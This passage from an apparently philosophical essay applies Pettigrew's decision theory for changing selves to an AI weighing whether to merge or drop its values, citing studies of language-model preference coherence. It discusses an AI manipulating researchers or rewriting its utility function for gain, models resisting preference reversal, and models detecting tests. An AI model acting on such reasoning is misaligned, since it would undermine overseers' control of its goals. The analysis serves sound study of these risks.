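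(0.707 − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

| Rate (*p*) | Present score for libraries alone | Break-even weight for dropping clinics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.609 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.512 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.414 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.268 |
| 0.707 or more | 0.707 or more | 0 |

The break-even weight falls as *p* rises, so it is never more than 0.707. If the successor's weight is above that, every rate favours dropping clinics. At lower weights, some rates favour it and others do not. With equal weights, only rates above 0.414 favour it. If an AI's rates ran only from 0.4 to 0.6, the results would be mixed only when the successor's weight was between 0.268 and 0.512, a narrower range that just includes equal weights. Above that range, all its rates would favour dropping clinics, and below it none would.

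Pettigrew briefly discusses this kind of agent at the end of his book. His method of measuring an outcome's utility requires a gamble that the agent considers exactly as good as the outcome, but there may be no such gamble if the agent's values are unsettled. Over a range of probabilities, the agent may prefer neither the gamble nor the outcome, yet not be indifferent between them. He therefore represents a self's values by a set of utility functions, and counts the self as preferring one outcome to another only if every function in the set assigns the first a higher utility.

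Giving each outcome a range of scores would be simpler, but Pettigrew points out that ranges lose information. In the budget example, an 80/20 split scores between 0.447 and 0.894 across all rates. If a tenth of the budget were wasted and the rest divided in the same proportions, the scores would run from 0.424 to 0.849. The ranges overlap, which suggests that the AI cannot rank the two plans, even though the plan without waste scores higher at every rate. Only the set of functions preserves this ranking, because it keeps the scores for each rate together.

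Pettigrew suggests two ways to combine different selves' sets of utility functions and does not choose between them. One extends the principle of minimal mutilation from single utility functions to sets. This requires a measure of distance between sets, and different measures give different results. If the distance between two sets is the distance between their closest members, then any set that overlaps every self's set is at distance zero from all of them, however much else it contains.

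The other method lists the possible histories of the agent's values, with one utility function for each self in each history. It then takes the weighted average within each history. This method can record facts about how values change that separate sets would miss. For example, an AI might be unable to say how much clinics matter today or how much they will matter tomorrow, but still be sure that they will matter more tomorrow. The list would then include only histories in which clinics gain importance.

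The second method is easy to apply to dropping clinics. Each history pairs one of the present AI's rates with the successor's single function. At equal weights, the averages for libraries alone run from 0.5 to 1, while an even split averages 0.707 in every history. No option has the highest average in all of them, so the AI needs a further rule beyond choosing the highest average. A cautious rule would have it keep its values unless the change had the higher average in every history, and a permissive one would allow either choice. Settling on a single rate would also remove the difficulty, but rates on either side of 0.414 give opposite answers about dropping clinics.

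### Rates that change from day to day

If the AI whose rate is 0.8 on odd days and 0.2 on even days receives a new budget every day, it gives libraries 94 per cent of the money on odd days and clinics 94 per cent on even days. The odd-day self scores odd days at 0.825 and even days at 0.388, and the even-day self does the reverse. Over many days, both selves give this pattern an average score of 0.606.

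If the AI merged its values at a rate of 0.5, it would split every budget evenly. The odd-day self, the even-day self and the merged successor would all score this at 0.707, so every set of weights favours merging over continuing to alternate. Merging does better because returns diminish, so each day's self loses less from an even split on its own days than it gains from an even split on the others. Unlike the pizza contract, this bargain does not require incomplete preferences, since the AI has a complete ranking on every day.

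An odd-day self would do better to fix the rate permanently at 0.8 than to merge, and an even-day self would do better to fix it at 0.2. If an odd-day self fixed the rate at 0.8, every later self would share its values and score every day at 0.825. Pettigrew's rule favours this over merging because no more even-day selves would exist to object. If past selves also counted, the earlier even-day selves would score a permanent rate of 0.8 at only 0.388, and merging at 0.5 would have the higher average if those selves had more than about 27 per cent of the weight.

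Dropping clinics is also attractive on odd days. The odd-day self scores a successor that values only libraries at 0.8, compared with 0.606 for alternating, so it would rather have a successor with no interest in clinics than one that neglects libraries half the time. The even-day self scores the same successor at 0.2. The AI is therefore most at risk of dropping a value on the days when it cares least about it, even if it will later care about it a great deal.

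### Whether an averaging agent needs to consolidate

An AI that already followed Pettigrew's rule in its everyday spending would have less reason to merge its values. If it gave equal weight to its odd-day and even-day selves, it would average a function with a rate of 0.8 and one with a rate of 0.2. The average has a rate of 0.5, so the AI would split every budget evenly. It would get the whole benefit of merging while its values kept changing from day to day.

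This works in general because the formula in Pettigrew's summary of his theory is the standard one for expected utility, with the weighted average in place of the agent's own utility function. An agent using it has one function to maximise at the moment of choice, however many selves contributed to the average. If the objection to plural values is inconsistency, averaging can answer it for any single decision.

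The answer is less secure over time, because the average stays the same only if the weights do. Suppose each day's self gave itself 70 per cent of the weight and the other day's self 30 per cent. The AI would then act on a rate of 0.62 on odd days and 0.38 on even days, and the share going to libraries would swing between 73 and 27 per cent. Both selves would score this pattern at 0.688, which is much better than 0.606 but still short of 0.707. Pettigrew suggests that the weights should partly reflect how closely the present self is connected to the others through shared memories, beliefs and values. Such weights would tend to shift whenever a new self took over.

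The rule also does not settle the exchange rates between values within a single self. It only combines the utility functions it takes from each self, which may be one function or, if the self's values are imprecise, a set. If an AI could not say today how libraries compare with clinics, averaging today's self with another that was equally unsure would not help.

Even where averaging works perfectly, the rule can favour changing values. The odd-day self gets 0.707 from a lasting compromise and 0.825 from fixing its own rate. An averaging AI therefore doesn't need to merge its values, but it may still have reason to prevent its other selves from coming into existence.

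### How well one utility function fits current models

Which of these forms real AI systems have is partly an empirical question. Most of the evidence comes from asking large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to choose between described outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They made each model say which of two outcomes it preferred and repeated the questions with the order reversed. They then fitted a statistical model that gave each outcome an average utility and a degree of random variation.

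Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. They also valued gambles closer to the average value of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

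A model whose choices fit one utility function well may still have several values, but the fit suggests that it trades them off at fixed rates. Mazeika and colleagues estimated some of these rates by asking models to choose between different numbers of lives saved in different countries, then fitting a curve to the answers for each country. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. If such rates are stable, the model has nothing left to merge, and it could become more single-minded only by dropping or replacing values.

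Other researchers doubt that the rates are so stable. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models whose parameters are public. The models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks called for judgement about which joke was funnier and whom a runaway car should hit. The other two had factual answers about the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The researchers used four wordings for each question and presented each pair in both orders.

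Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test for a single ranking than looking for cycles. If a model has one ranking and its errors are independent random noise, then a model that chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time, and B over C 70 per cent of the time, should choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. A model that chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time would fail this test without producing a cycle. The models violated the condition more than a single ranking with such noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

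Some of the failures were also cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them each time it answers. They tested this by fitting a mixture of up to five rankings and using it to predict choices they had left out of the fit. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

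The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can have very few cycles and still fail the stricter test. Model size may also explain some of the difference, since Mazeika and colleagues found the best fit in the largest models, while the later study tested fairly small ones. One of the larger models in that later study, Google's Gemma 4 31B, needed only a single ranking for the car dilemmas.

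*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested the sizes of preferences as well as their order. The researchers gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's wishes and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked what change in price would make the person indifferent between two offers. If the models were using one utility function, the answers should match. For example, someone who would pay 300 dollars for one flight and 200 for another should be indifferent between them when the first costs 100 dollars more. The answers disagreed by large amounts, especially between the two types of question, and repeating the questions did not average out the disagreement.

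In this study, models judged other people's preferences, so it gives little direct evidence of what the models themselves value. But it identifies a weakness that could affect any attempt to apply Pettigrew's rule to them. The rule takes a weighted average, which requires the sizes of utilities, and a model might rank outcomes consistently while giving sizes that change with the form of the question.

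### How models handle conflicts between values

The car dilemmas come closest of these tests to a conflict between values, because a model has to decide whether age, pregnancy, social status or obedience to the law matters more. Chawla and colleagues calculated an effective number of rankings for each model, which is 1 if a single ranking accounts for all its choices and rises as other rankings account for more of them.

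| Who made the choices | Effective number of rankings in the car dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| Human participants | 2.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |

The human choices came from an earlier experiment with many participants, so their figure reflects differences among those participants. One ranking, with 59 per cent of the weight, gave priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, gave priority to doctors, executives and others of high status. Gemma 4 31B's choices matched the first ranking and showed no sign of the second.

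If a model really draws on a different ranking from one answer to the next, it resembles the AI whose rates change from day to day, except that its changes are irregular. Merging the rankings could then be worthwhile by the standards of each one, for the same reason that the odd-day and even-day selves both preferred an even split. But that gain depended on being able to compromise, as the selves could by dividing a budget. A model forced to choose which person a car should hit has no middle option.

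The rankings may not represent separate sets of values. Several models also needed more than one ranking for the factual tasks, where no values were in conflict. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items. Similar confusion could contribute to the moral choices, although they interpret those as reflecting different systems of value. They also say that related errors across questions could look like multiple rankings, and that nobody has yet confirmed the rankings by examining the models' reasoning or internal workings. The highest figures need particular care because the method became less accurate in trials with five known rankings.

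It is also unclear how much a fitted ranking affects what a model does outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted separate utility rankings for religions, animal species, countries and policies in seven models. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

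A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when prompted to, as entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. They also responded to what the sponsor would fund. When it was something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against entries with no outcome attached.

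Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking in forced choices is not evidence that a model is motivated to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Their experiment measured writing quality, so it does not show whether the rankings would guide a model choosing directly how to spend a budget. Still, their result makes it risky to assume that a utility function fitted to a model's answers would govern its choice about its own future values.

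### What models choose about changes to their values

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about changes to their own preferences. They took pairs of outcomes that a model clearly ranked and described futures in which that ranking was reversed. They then measured how much the model valued these futures and compared this with how strongly it held the original preferences. Larger models were more averse than smaller ones to reversing their strongest preferences.

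We would expect this pattern from Omohundro and Bostrom's argument for keeping one's goals. Mazeika and colleagues note that the result does not show models actively resisting changes to their values. The test also concerned reversals, which are more like replacing a value than merging several. A model could strongly oppose having a preference reversed but not object to settling, for the first time, the rate at which it trades one value against another.

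Newer models may be harder to study in this way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A forced choice about the model's own future preferences is an unusual question, so a model alert to testing could easily recognise it as a test.

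## Whether a unified successor is easier to satisfy

The break-even weight of 0.414 for dropping clinics comes from comparing the libraries-only successor's score of 1 with the present AI's 0.707. The comparison makes sense only if a point represents the same strength of desire on both scales, and the two utility functions don't guarantee this.

### How conflict limits satisfaction

The present AI falls short of 1 because its two values compete for one budget, not simply because it has two values. If one building could house both a library and a clinic at no extra cost, all the money would serve both values. The AI would then score 1 without giving up either value, and a successor with one value could do no better.

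When values compete, having more of them lowers the break-even weight, which is the least weight the successor's score needs to justify dropping all but one value. Suppose an AI cares equally about *N* services and gives each 1/*N* of the budget. Each value then reaches 1/√*N*, so the AI scores 1/√*N* overall. If it dropped all its values but one, the present AI would score the result at 1/*N* and the successor would score it at 1. The break-even weight then simplifies to 1/(1 + √*N*), which is 0.414 for two values, 0.333 for four and 0.091 for a hundred. These figures all depend on the assumption that the successor scores the result at 1.

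### Why the two scores need a common scale

Measuring utility by gambles starts with assigning any number to the worst outcome and any higher number to the best. Because these numbers are arbitrary, two selves' utilities may be on different scales. Pettigrew compares averaging them to the mistake of calculating the Earth's average temperature from northern readings in Celsius and southern readings in Fahrenheit.

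A self's choices between gambles show how its utilities are spaced, but not how large they are compared with another self's. The libraries-only successor would be indifferent between half the budget for certain and a 70.7 per cent chance of the whole budget, whether it cared about libraries a great deal or hardly at all. Multiplying all its utilities by ten, or adding ten to each, would change none of its choices, but could change the present AI's choice about whether to create it.

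Goldstein's sweetening depends on this kind of multiplication. A successor that valued each staple at 1 would make staples just as single-mindedly as one that valued each at 10, so the higher figure gives the AI a reason to accept the new goal only if it reflects a real difference between the two successors.

Pettigrew thinks such differences exist. He treats the strength of a desire as a real psychological quantity that affects how disappointed people are when they miss out, how strongly they hope and what risks they will take. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who wrote that someone must value education very highly if he risks his life to get a university education, perhaps by escaping a government that bars him from one. Willingness to take risks is evidence of strong desire, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature, and both can mislead.

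This evidence is least useful for an agent with only one value. The student's risk was informative because he presumably also wanted to stay alive. The libraries-only successor cares about nothing else, so it would sacrifice anything else for a slightly better library, even if its concern for libraries were faint. Dropping a value therefore makes an agent act as if it intensely desires what remains, whether or not that desire has grown.

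### Methods for comparing people

Economists and philosophers face the same difficulty when they compare the utilities of different people, and Pettigrew considers whether their solutions work for different selves. Harsanyi's solution relies on empathy. Suppose Aneri knows two friends, Ben and Camille, very well. She might judge whether it is better to be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and which gambles between such positions are as good as getting one of them for sure. Her judgements would then place both friends' utilities on a single scale. She would have to set her own tastes aside, because her ranking of two outcomes for Ben has to match his.

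People may find it easier to empathise with their future selves than with their friends, but probably not when their values are about to change a lot. Pettigrew isn't sure he could judge whether losing his job now would be worse than being a parent whose child had lost their job. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can make such judgements before a transformative experience, which changes what a person values and teaches them what a new kind of life is like.

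*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) identifies a further limit. Someone who could not take on another person's characteristics without ceasing to be who they are cannot fully put themselves in that person's place. An AI trying to imagine having no concern for clinics might be in this position. Greaves and Lederman find preferences about being other people easier to make sense of than others have, but they still conclude that these preferences are not a promising basis for comparing well-being. An AI does have one advantage over Aneri, because it could run a copy of its successor and watch what the copy chose, but the copy would make the same choices whatever scale was used.

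The zero-one rule gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, which requires no empathy. The break-even weight of 0.414 relies on this rule, because both of the AI's utility functions run from 0, when neither service has any money, to 1, when each has an amount equal to the whole budget.

Pettigrew's counterexample is Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying ways for a life to go. Each new horror becomes the bottom of his utility scale, which raises the utility of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream. Kimmy keeps imagining more wonderful lives, so the utility of the ice cream falls for her, yet neither of them has come to value lemon ice cream any differently.

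The budget example has the same weakness. If the successor imagined a budget four times as large, all spent on libraries, that outcome would score 1 and the actual budget would score only 0.5. The result also depends on whether the scale includes outcomes that nobody can afford. The present AI scores 0.707 because the top of its scale is an outcome in which each service has a full budget. If the scale covered only what one budget could buy, an even split would be the present AI's best outcome and would score 1. The successor could not improve on that, so no weight would favour dropping clinics.

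Pettigrew also discusses people who report lower well-being just after a calamity but soon report about as much as before. One explanation is that they now compare their lives with a worse worst case, as the zero-one rule would require. He replies that this explains only what they report, and that imagining a new worst outcome is unlikely to change how much they really value their situation. Likewise, a successor that reported complete satisfaction might only want fewer things than the original system and have them all.

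### Looking for something that stays the same

Two scales can also be aligned by finding two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves. Pettigrew adapts this idea from Jacob Ross's work on moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which theory of rights is correct may know that all the candidates agree about outcomes in which nobody violates any rights, and can use two of those outcomes as fixed points. Ice cream seems to give Aneri similar fixed points, since she will presumably enjoy chocolate and vanilla as much after joining the police as before.

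But utilities belong first to complete outcomes, which specify everything the selves care about, including Aneri's job. Once her values change, she rates every outcome with police work more highly than before and every outcome with conservation work less highly, whatever ice cream she eats. Leaving the job out of the description doesn't avoid this, because the later Aneri knows that she is a police officer. For her, "eating chocolate ice cream" means eating it as a police officer, and she values that more than her earlier self valued eating it in either job.

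There seem to be too many fixed points in the AI's case. Perhaps the present AI and its successor agree about every outcome in which clinics receive nothing, because all the present AI's satisfaction then comes from libraries. Or perhaps they agree about every outcome in which clinics receive as much as the whole budget, because the present AI then falls short only on libraries. Both suggestions look natural, but they lead to different scales.

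Aneri can truthfully say that having chocolate instead of vanilla makes as much difference to her as it used to. Pettigrew calls this the fixed interval solution. It suits an AI that drops a value, because the part of its utility function about libraries can stay as it was. Raising the libraries' share from nothing to the whole budget is worth 0.5 to the present AI, so it would also be worth 0.5 to the successor. This gives the two selves a common unit of utility but not a common zero.

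### Why the zero matters

Many group decisions require members' utilities to share a unit but not a zero point. Suppose a committee has two permanent members, one who cares about libraries and one about clinics, and chooses a budget by averaging their utilities equally. Adding 100 to all of the first member's utilities raises the average for every plan by 50, so the best plan stays the same.

Pettigrew shows that this is no longer true when different options create different selves. The libraries-only successor exists only if the AI drops clinics. At equal weights, adding 100 to its utilities raises the average for dropping clinics by 50 and leaves the average for keeping both values unchanged. More generally, adding a constant β to the utilities of a successor with weight *w* adds *w*β to the value of creating it. If *w* is above zero, a large enough positive or negative β can reverse any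 verdict. The selves' utilities therefore need a common zero as well as a common unit. He adds that the same applies to groups of people when the options affect who belongs to the group or what its members value.

The table below uses three scales for the choice about clinics. The present AI would behave the same on all three, and so would its successor.

| Scale | Keeping both values | Dropping clinics, by present values | Dropping clinics, by successor's values | Break-even weight |
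|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each self's range runs from 0 to 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.414 |
| Same unit, counting up from nothing achieved | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Same unit, counting down from full satisfaction | −0.293 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.414 |

In the second row, the successor cares about libraries as strongly as the present AI does but no longer cares about clinics. Both selves score a libraries-only budget at 0.5, so their weighted average is 0.5 whatever the weights, which is less than the 0.707 for keeping both values.

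In the third row, a self scores 0 when it has everything it wants and less than 0 when it falls short. An even split leaves each value 0.293 short, and each counts for half, so keeping both values scores −0.293. If everything is spent on libraries, clinics get nothing, so the present AI's score is −0.5 and the successor's is 0. The present AI still loses 0.207 and the two selves' scores still differ by 0.5, so the break-even weight is 0.414 again.

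These two scales give libraries the same importance but differ in how they count what happens when the AI stops wanting something. If it stops caring about clinics, it loses a source of satisfaction on the scale that counts up and a source of frustration on the scale that counts down.

The first and third rows match only because the successor gets everything it wants. If it wasted half the budget, it would score 0.707 on the first scale, no better than the present AI, and no weight would favour creating it. On the scale that counts down, it would score −0.146, which is better than the present AI's −0.293, and the break-even weight would be 0.707.

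Neither zero is obviously right. If we count down, a self that wanted nothing would be as satisfied as any self could be. If we count up, an agent has a reason to collect desires. Suppose the AI could come to care about parks as strongly as it cares about libraries and clinics. Its successor would split the budget equally among the three and score that division at 0.866, while the present AI would score it at 0.577. The break-even weight is about 0.449, so equal weights favour taking on a third value, even though no weight on this scale favours dropping clinics.

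### Matching intervals

Pettigrew's own proposal, the matching intervals solution, sets both the zero and the unit. It compares a change over time in how much someone values one outcome with the difference in how much they value two outcomes at a single time. Suppose Aneri now assigns a utility of 2 to being a police officer who eats vanilla ice cream and 3 to being one who eats chocolate. She judges that her later self would value the chocolate outcome more than she does now, by the same amount as she now prefers chocolate to vanilla. Its utility for her later self is therefore 4. A second match of this kind, for a different outcome, determines the rest of the later self's scale. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to ask Aneri to compare differences in this way, which doesn't require her to sense the absolute strength of a desire.

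The AI needs only one such comparison to choose, because only one of the successor's utilities enters the average. The present AI values an even split 0.207 more than libraries alone. Let *d* be how much more the successor would value a libraries-only budget than the present AI does. The break-even weight is then 0.207/*d*, so dropping clinics can be the better choice only if *d* is greater than 0.207. In the first and third rows of the table *d* is 0.5, and in the second it is zero.

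The AI probably could not estimate *d* reliably. Pettigrew expects a later self to have some insight into its own past, but the AI has to decide before that later self exists. It could build a trial version of the successor, give it the present AI's records and ask it for a figure. But the answer would be suspect, because a libraries-only system would want the whole budget to go to libraries, and a high figure would help to secure that. Current systems may also lack a stable answer, since the sizes of preference that Ford and colleagues got from language models changed with the form of the question.

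If there is a fact about how strongly the successor would care, the AI can at least allow for its uncertainty about it. In an earlier paper, *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew recommended treating uncertainty about one's future utilities like any other uncertainty, and estimating them from evidence such as surveys of parents. Suppose the AI thinks that the successor is equally likely to score 1 or 0.5. The expected score is 0.75, and the break-even weight doubles to 0.828. At equal weights, the AI should drop clinics only if it is more than 83 per cent confident in the higher score. But the paper did not explain how different selves come to share a scale, and a survey cannot provide one if each parent uses their own scale.

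### Whether there is anything to compare

There may be no fact about how a successor's satisfaction compares with the present AI's. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising the problem of comparing utilities between selves, in 2015. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites Briggs for the resemblance between choosing for future selves and dividing resources between different people. If one person's gain can't be meaningfully compared with another's, the same may be true of an AI and its successor, even if they run on the same machine.

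The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Paul's objections that Pettigrew's rule treats our future selves as third parties and assumes we can make meaningful comparisons between them. The entry mentions research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as evidence that such comparisons are difficult. It also describes Briggs's alternative, which gives a person's actual preferences priority over those they would have had if things had gone differently, but does not put present preferences above future ones. This alternative seems hard to apply to the AI, because the successor's preferences will be actual only if the AI decides to create it.

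List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, likens comparing utilities between people to translating between languages. Even the strongest evidence he considers fits more than one way of comparing two people's utilities. If no further fact settles which way is right, the comparison is indeterminate, although he thinks there are non-arbitrary ways to choose among them.

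An AI might have better evidence about its successor than people have about each other, since it could read all of the successor's code. But finding √*s* in the code instead of ½√*s* would mean little unless the size of the number had some effect. It could have an effect if the system devoted more computing power to tasks with more utility at stake. The number would then play part of the role that Pettigrew assigns to strength of desire. This might justify a common unit, but it would not show whether lacking a desire is better or worse than having it half satisfied.

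The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether these approaches succeed, but reports wide agreement that future preferences can matter only if such comparisons are possible. If they are impossible, the weighted average is undefined whenever both selves have some weight. The rule would then support neither merging the values nor refusing to merge them, and the AI would need some other reason to keep its values.

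### What the successor would have to be like

Suppose a common scale does exist, with zero meaning that nothing is achieved. No weight favours dropping clinics unless the successor cares about libraries more than 1.41 times as strongly as the present AI does. Equal weights favour it only above about 1.83 times. Under the zero-one rule, this concern in effect doubles, as if the AI had a fixed stock of concern and moved the clinics' half to libraries. Some agents may work like this. A person who gives up one of two hobbies, for example, may come to care more about the other. But deleting the clinics term from a utility function does not by itself strengthen the libraries term.

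The successor could also do better without caring more about libraries, if lacking a concern for clinics were as good as having that concern partly satisfied. Counting up treats the missing concern as satisfied to level 0, and counting down treats it as satisfied to level 1. Some weight favours dropping clinics if the right level is above 0.414, and equal weights favour it if the level is above 0.828. The present AI already satisfies its clinics value to 0.707, so for equal weights to favour dropping clinics, not caring about them would have to be better than caring about them and being as well satisfied as the AI is now.

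Merging does not give the successor this advantage, because a merged successor still has to divide one budget between two services. A successor that cared only about parks would escape the conflict, but it would share no value with the present AI, so there would be no unchanged interval to set even a common unit for their scales. The break-even weight of 0.707 for replacing both values with parks assumed that the successor's score of 1 was on the present AI's scale. For any weight to favour that change, the successor would have to value fully funded parks more than the present AI values an even split between libraries and clinics.

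## Whether ease of satisfaction favours unity or lower standards

Even if the zero-to-one scale is right, and equal weights therefore favour dropping clinics, this is not specifically an argument for having one coherent goal. The only thing about the successor that counts in Pettigrew's rule is its score, and a successor can reach 1 either by caring about fewer things or by having lower standards for them.

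### Pettigrew's Stoic objection

Pettigrew raises the problem himself and calls it the Stoic objection. If values adapt to surroundings, as Aneri's would in the police, people can partly choose what they will later value. He imagines someone with a past, a present and a future self, each with a third of the weight. In the simpler version, the person cannot change the world. If the person's values stayed the same, all three selves would score the world at *m*, but if the person came to like it better, the future self would score it at a higher figure, *n*. The average would rise from *m* to (2*m* + *n*)/3, so under the rule the person should make the change. The same holds whenever the future self has any weight, because the other selves lose nothing. By this reasoning, someone who cannot change a misogynist society should learn to approve of it.

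In the other version, the person can improve the world. Activism would make society less oppressive, and all three selves would score the result at *n*. Alternatively, the person could leave society alone and come to value it as it is. The past and present selves would score that at *m*, which is now less than *n*, and the future self would score it at *k*, which is more than *n*. Adapting has an average of (2*m* + *k*)/3, so it beats activism when

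*k* > 3*n* − 2*m*.

If the oppressive society is worth 2 to the person now and the improved one is worth 4, adapting is the better choice once the future self would score the oppressive society above 8. This threshold comes from the break-even formula with a successor weight of one third. Pettigrew finds the result intolerable.

Dropping clinics has the same structure as adapting to oppression, since the present AI thinks the result is worse and the successor likes it. With *m* at 0.5 and *n* at 0.707, the successor would have to score above 1.121 if past selves are counted, which is impossible on a zero-to-one scale. When only the present AI and its successor count, the threshold falls to 2*n* − *m*, or 0.914, and the successor's score of 1 is enough. Equal weights therefore favour dropping clinics only if the AI leaves out its past selves.

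Under the rule, rising standards also count against a choice. Pettigrew's Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards above what the novel achieves. Her later disappointment is a reason not to write it.

In *The desire machine*, Forrester (2024) describes the extreme case, a machine that makes people desire everything that happens. Someone choosing between a desire to go to Mars and a desire to take up woodworking might sensibly choose woodworking because it is easier to satisfy. But Forrester points out that if easily satisfied desires are better, the best desires are those the world already satisfies.

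### Goldstein's reward-hacking problem

An AI that used Pettigrew's rule would have a similar incentive. Goldstein notes that a system that values each paperclip at 1 could gain by rewriting its utility function so that each counts for 10. If its researchers were the only ones who could make the change, it would have a reason to manipulate them into making it.

Suppose the rewriting took up all the AI's remaining time, so that it made only its first 500 paperclips. At equal weights this would score 2,750, the same as switching to staples, while carrying on with paperclips would score 1,000. The AI should therefore stop work and rewrite itself. It wants paperclips both before and after the rewrite, so none of the gain comes from greater coherence.

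Goldstein suggests penalising effort as well as reducing the weight of such successors. The AI would use the weighted average only for actions that took little effort, perhaps measured in computation, and would judge all others by its present utilities. Researchers who wanted to change its goal could make the switch easy, while a long campaign to manipulate them would count as high effort. He accepts that this fails if the AI can rewrite itself with little effort, and that it might still try many small, easy manipulations. The penalty probably wouldn't prevent the AI from dropping clinics, because that might only require deleting one term from a formula.

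A zero-to-one scale blocks this form of reward hacking, because each self's best outcome scores 1 no matter how much that self values a paperclip. But the AI can still change which outcomes count as best.

### A contented successor with both values

Consider a successor that values libraries and clinics equally but counts 0.7 of each as full satisfaction. Its utility function is

½ min(√*s*/0.7, 1) + ½ min(√(1 − *s*)/0.7, 1),

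where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, so anything above 0.7 adds nothing. Suppose it still splits the budget evenly. Each value reaches 0.707, and the successor scores 1. The present AI scores this budget at 0.707, the same as if it had not changed, so any weight on the successor favours the change.

The contented successor also scores higher than the libraries-only one. Its weighted average is 0.707(1 − *w*) + *w*, while the libraries-only successor's is 0.5(1 − *w*) + *w*. The difference is 0.207(1 − *w*), which is positive at every successor weight below 1 and zero at 1. Both successors are fully satisfied by their own standards, so giving up clinics adds nothing to the successor's score and lowers the present self's by 0.207.

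The libraries-only successor scores 1 only because it has stopped counting clinics, just as the contented successor does only because it has stopped counting what is missing. A zero-to-one scale allows both scores, and anyone who dismisses the contented successor's score as relabelling has the same reason to dismiss the libraries-only successor's.

Giving coherence some value of its own in the rule would not help the case for dropping clinics, because the present AI already has a single utility function. Forrester considers norms of coherence, such as not desiring both a thing and its opposite, and finds them too easy to meet. Someone with no desires at all satisfies them perfectly, but would be better off gaining some.

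### Whether the contented successor is available and keeps working

The contented successor may not be available. Designers might offer to build only a system that values libraries alone, and an AI whose values came from training might be unable to adjust its standards precisely. For an AI whose utility function is an explicit formula, though, capping a term should be about as easy as deleting one. If dropping clinics were the only possible change, a successor weight above 0.414 would still favour it, but only because the AI had no other way to become easier to satisfy.

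A more serious worry is that a contented successor might stop early. Forrester expects people who leave the desire machine to become lethargic because they don't want anything to be different. A successor content with 0.7 of each value could stop once each service had 49 per cent of the budget, and the present AI would lose very little. If the successor were content with 0.5 of each, it could stop after giving each service a quarter of the budget, leaving half the money unspent. The present AI would score this at 0.5, the same as dropping clinics. With any lower standard, a successor that stopped early would do worse than the libraries-only one.

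Stopping early matters more if the budget might grow. The successor content with 0.7 would leave any extra money unspent, while the libraries-only successor would spend it all. Once the budget had nearly doubled, the present AI would prefer the libraries-only successor.

The opposite extreme is a successor that is satisfied if nothing is built. No successor could have a goal that is more unified or takes less work to satisfy. The present AI scores building nothing at 0 and the successor scores it at 1, so the break-even weight is 0.707. With a successor weight of 0.8, the rule would require the AI to become this successor and leave the town with neither service.

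| Successor | Present AI's score | Successor's score | Average at equal weights | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with 0.7 of each, splits the whole budget | 0.707 | 1 | 0.854 | 0 |
| Content with 0.7 of each, stops there | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.024 |
| Content with 0.5 of each, stops there | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.414 |
| Cares only about libraries | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.414 |
| Satisfied if nothing is built | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 |

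### Accepting the Stoic result

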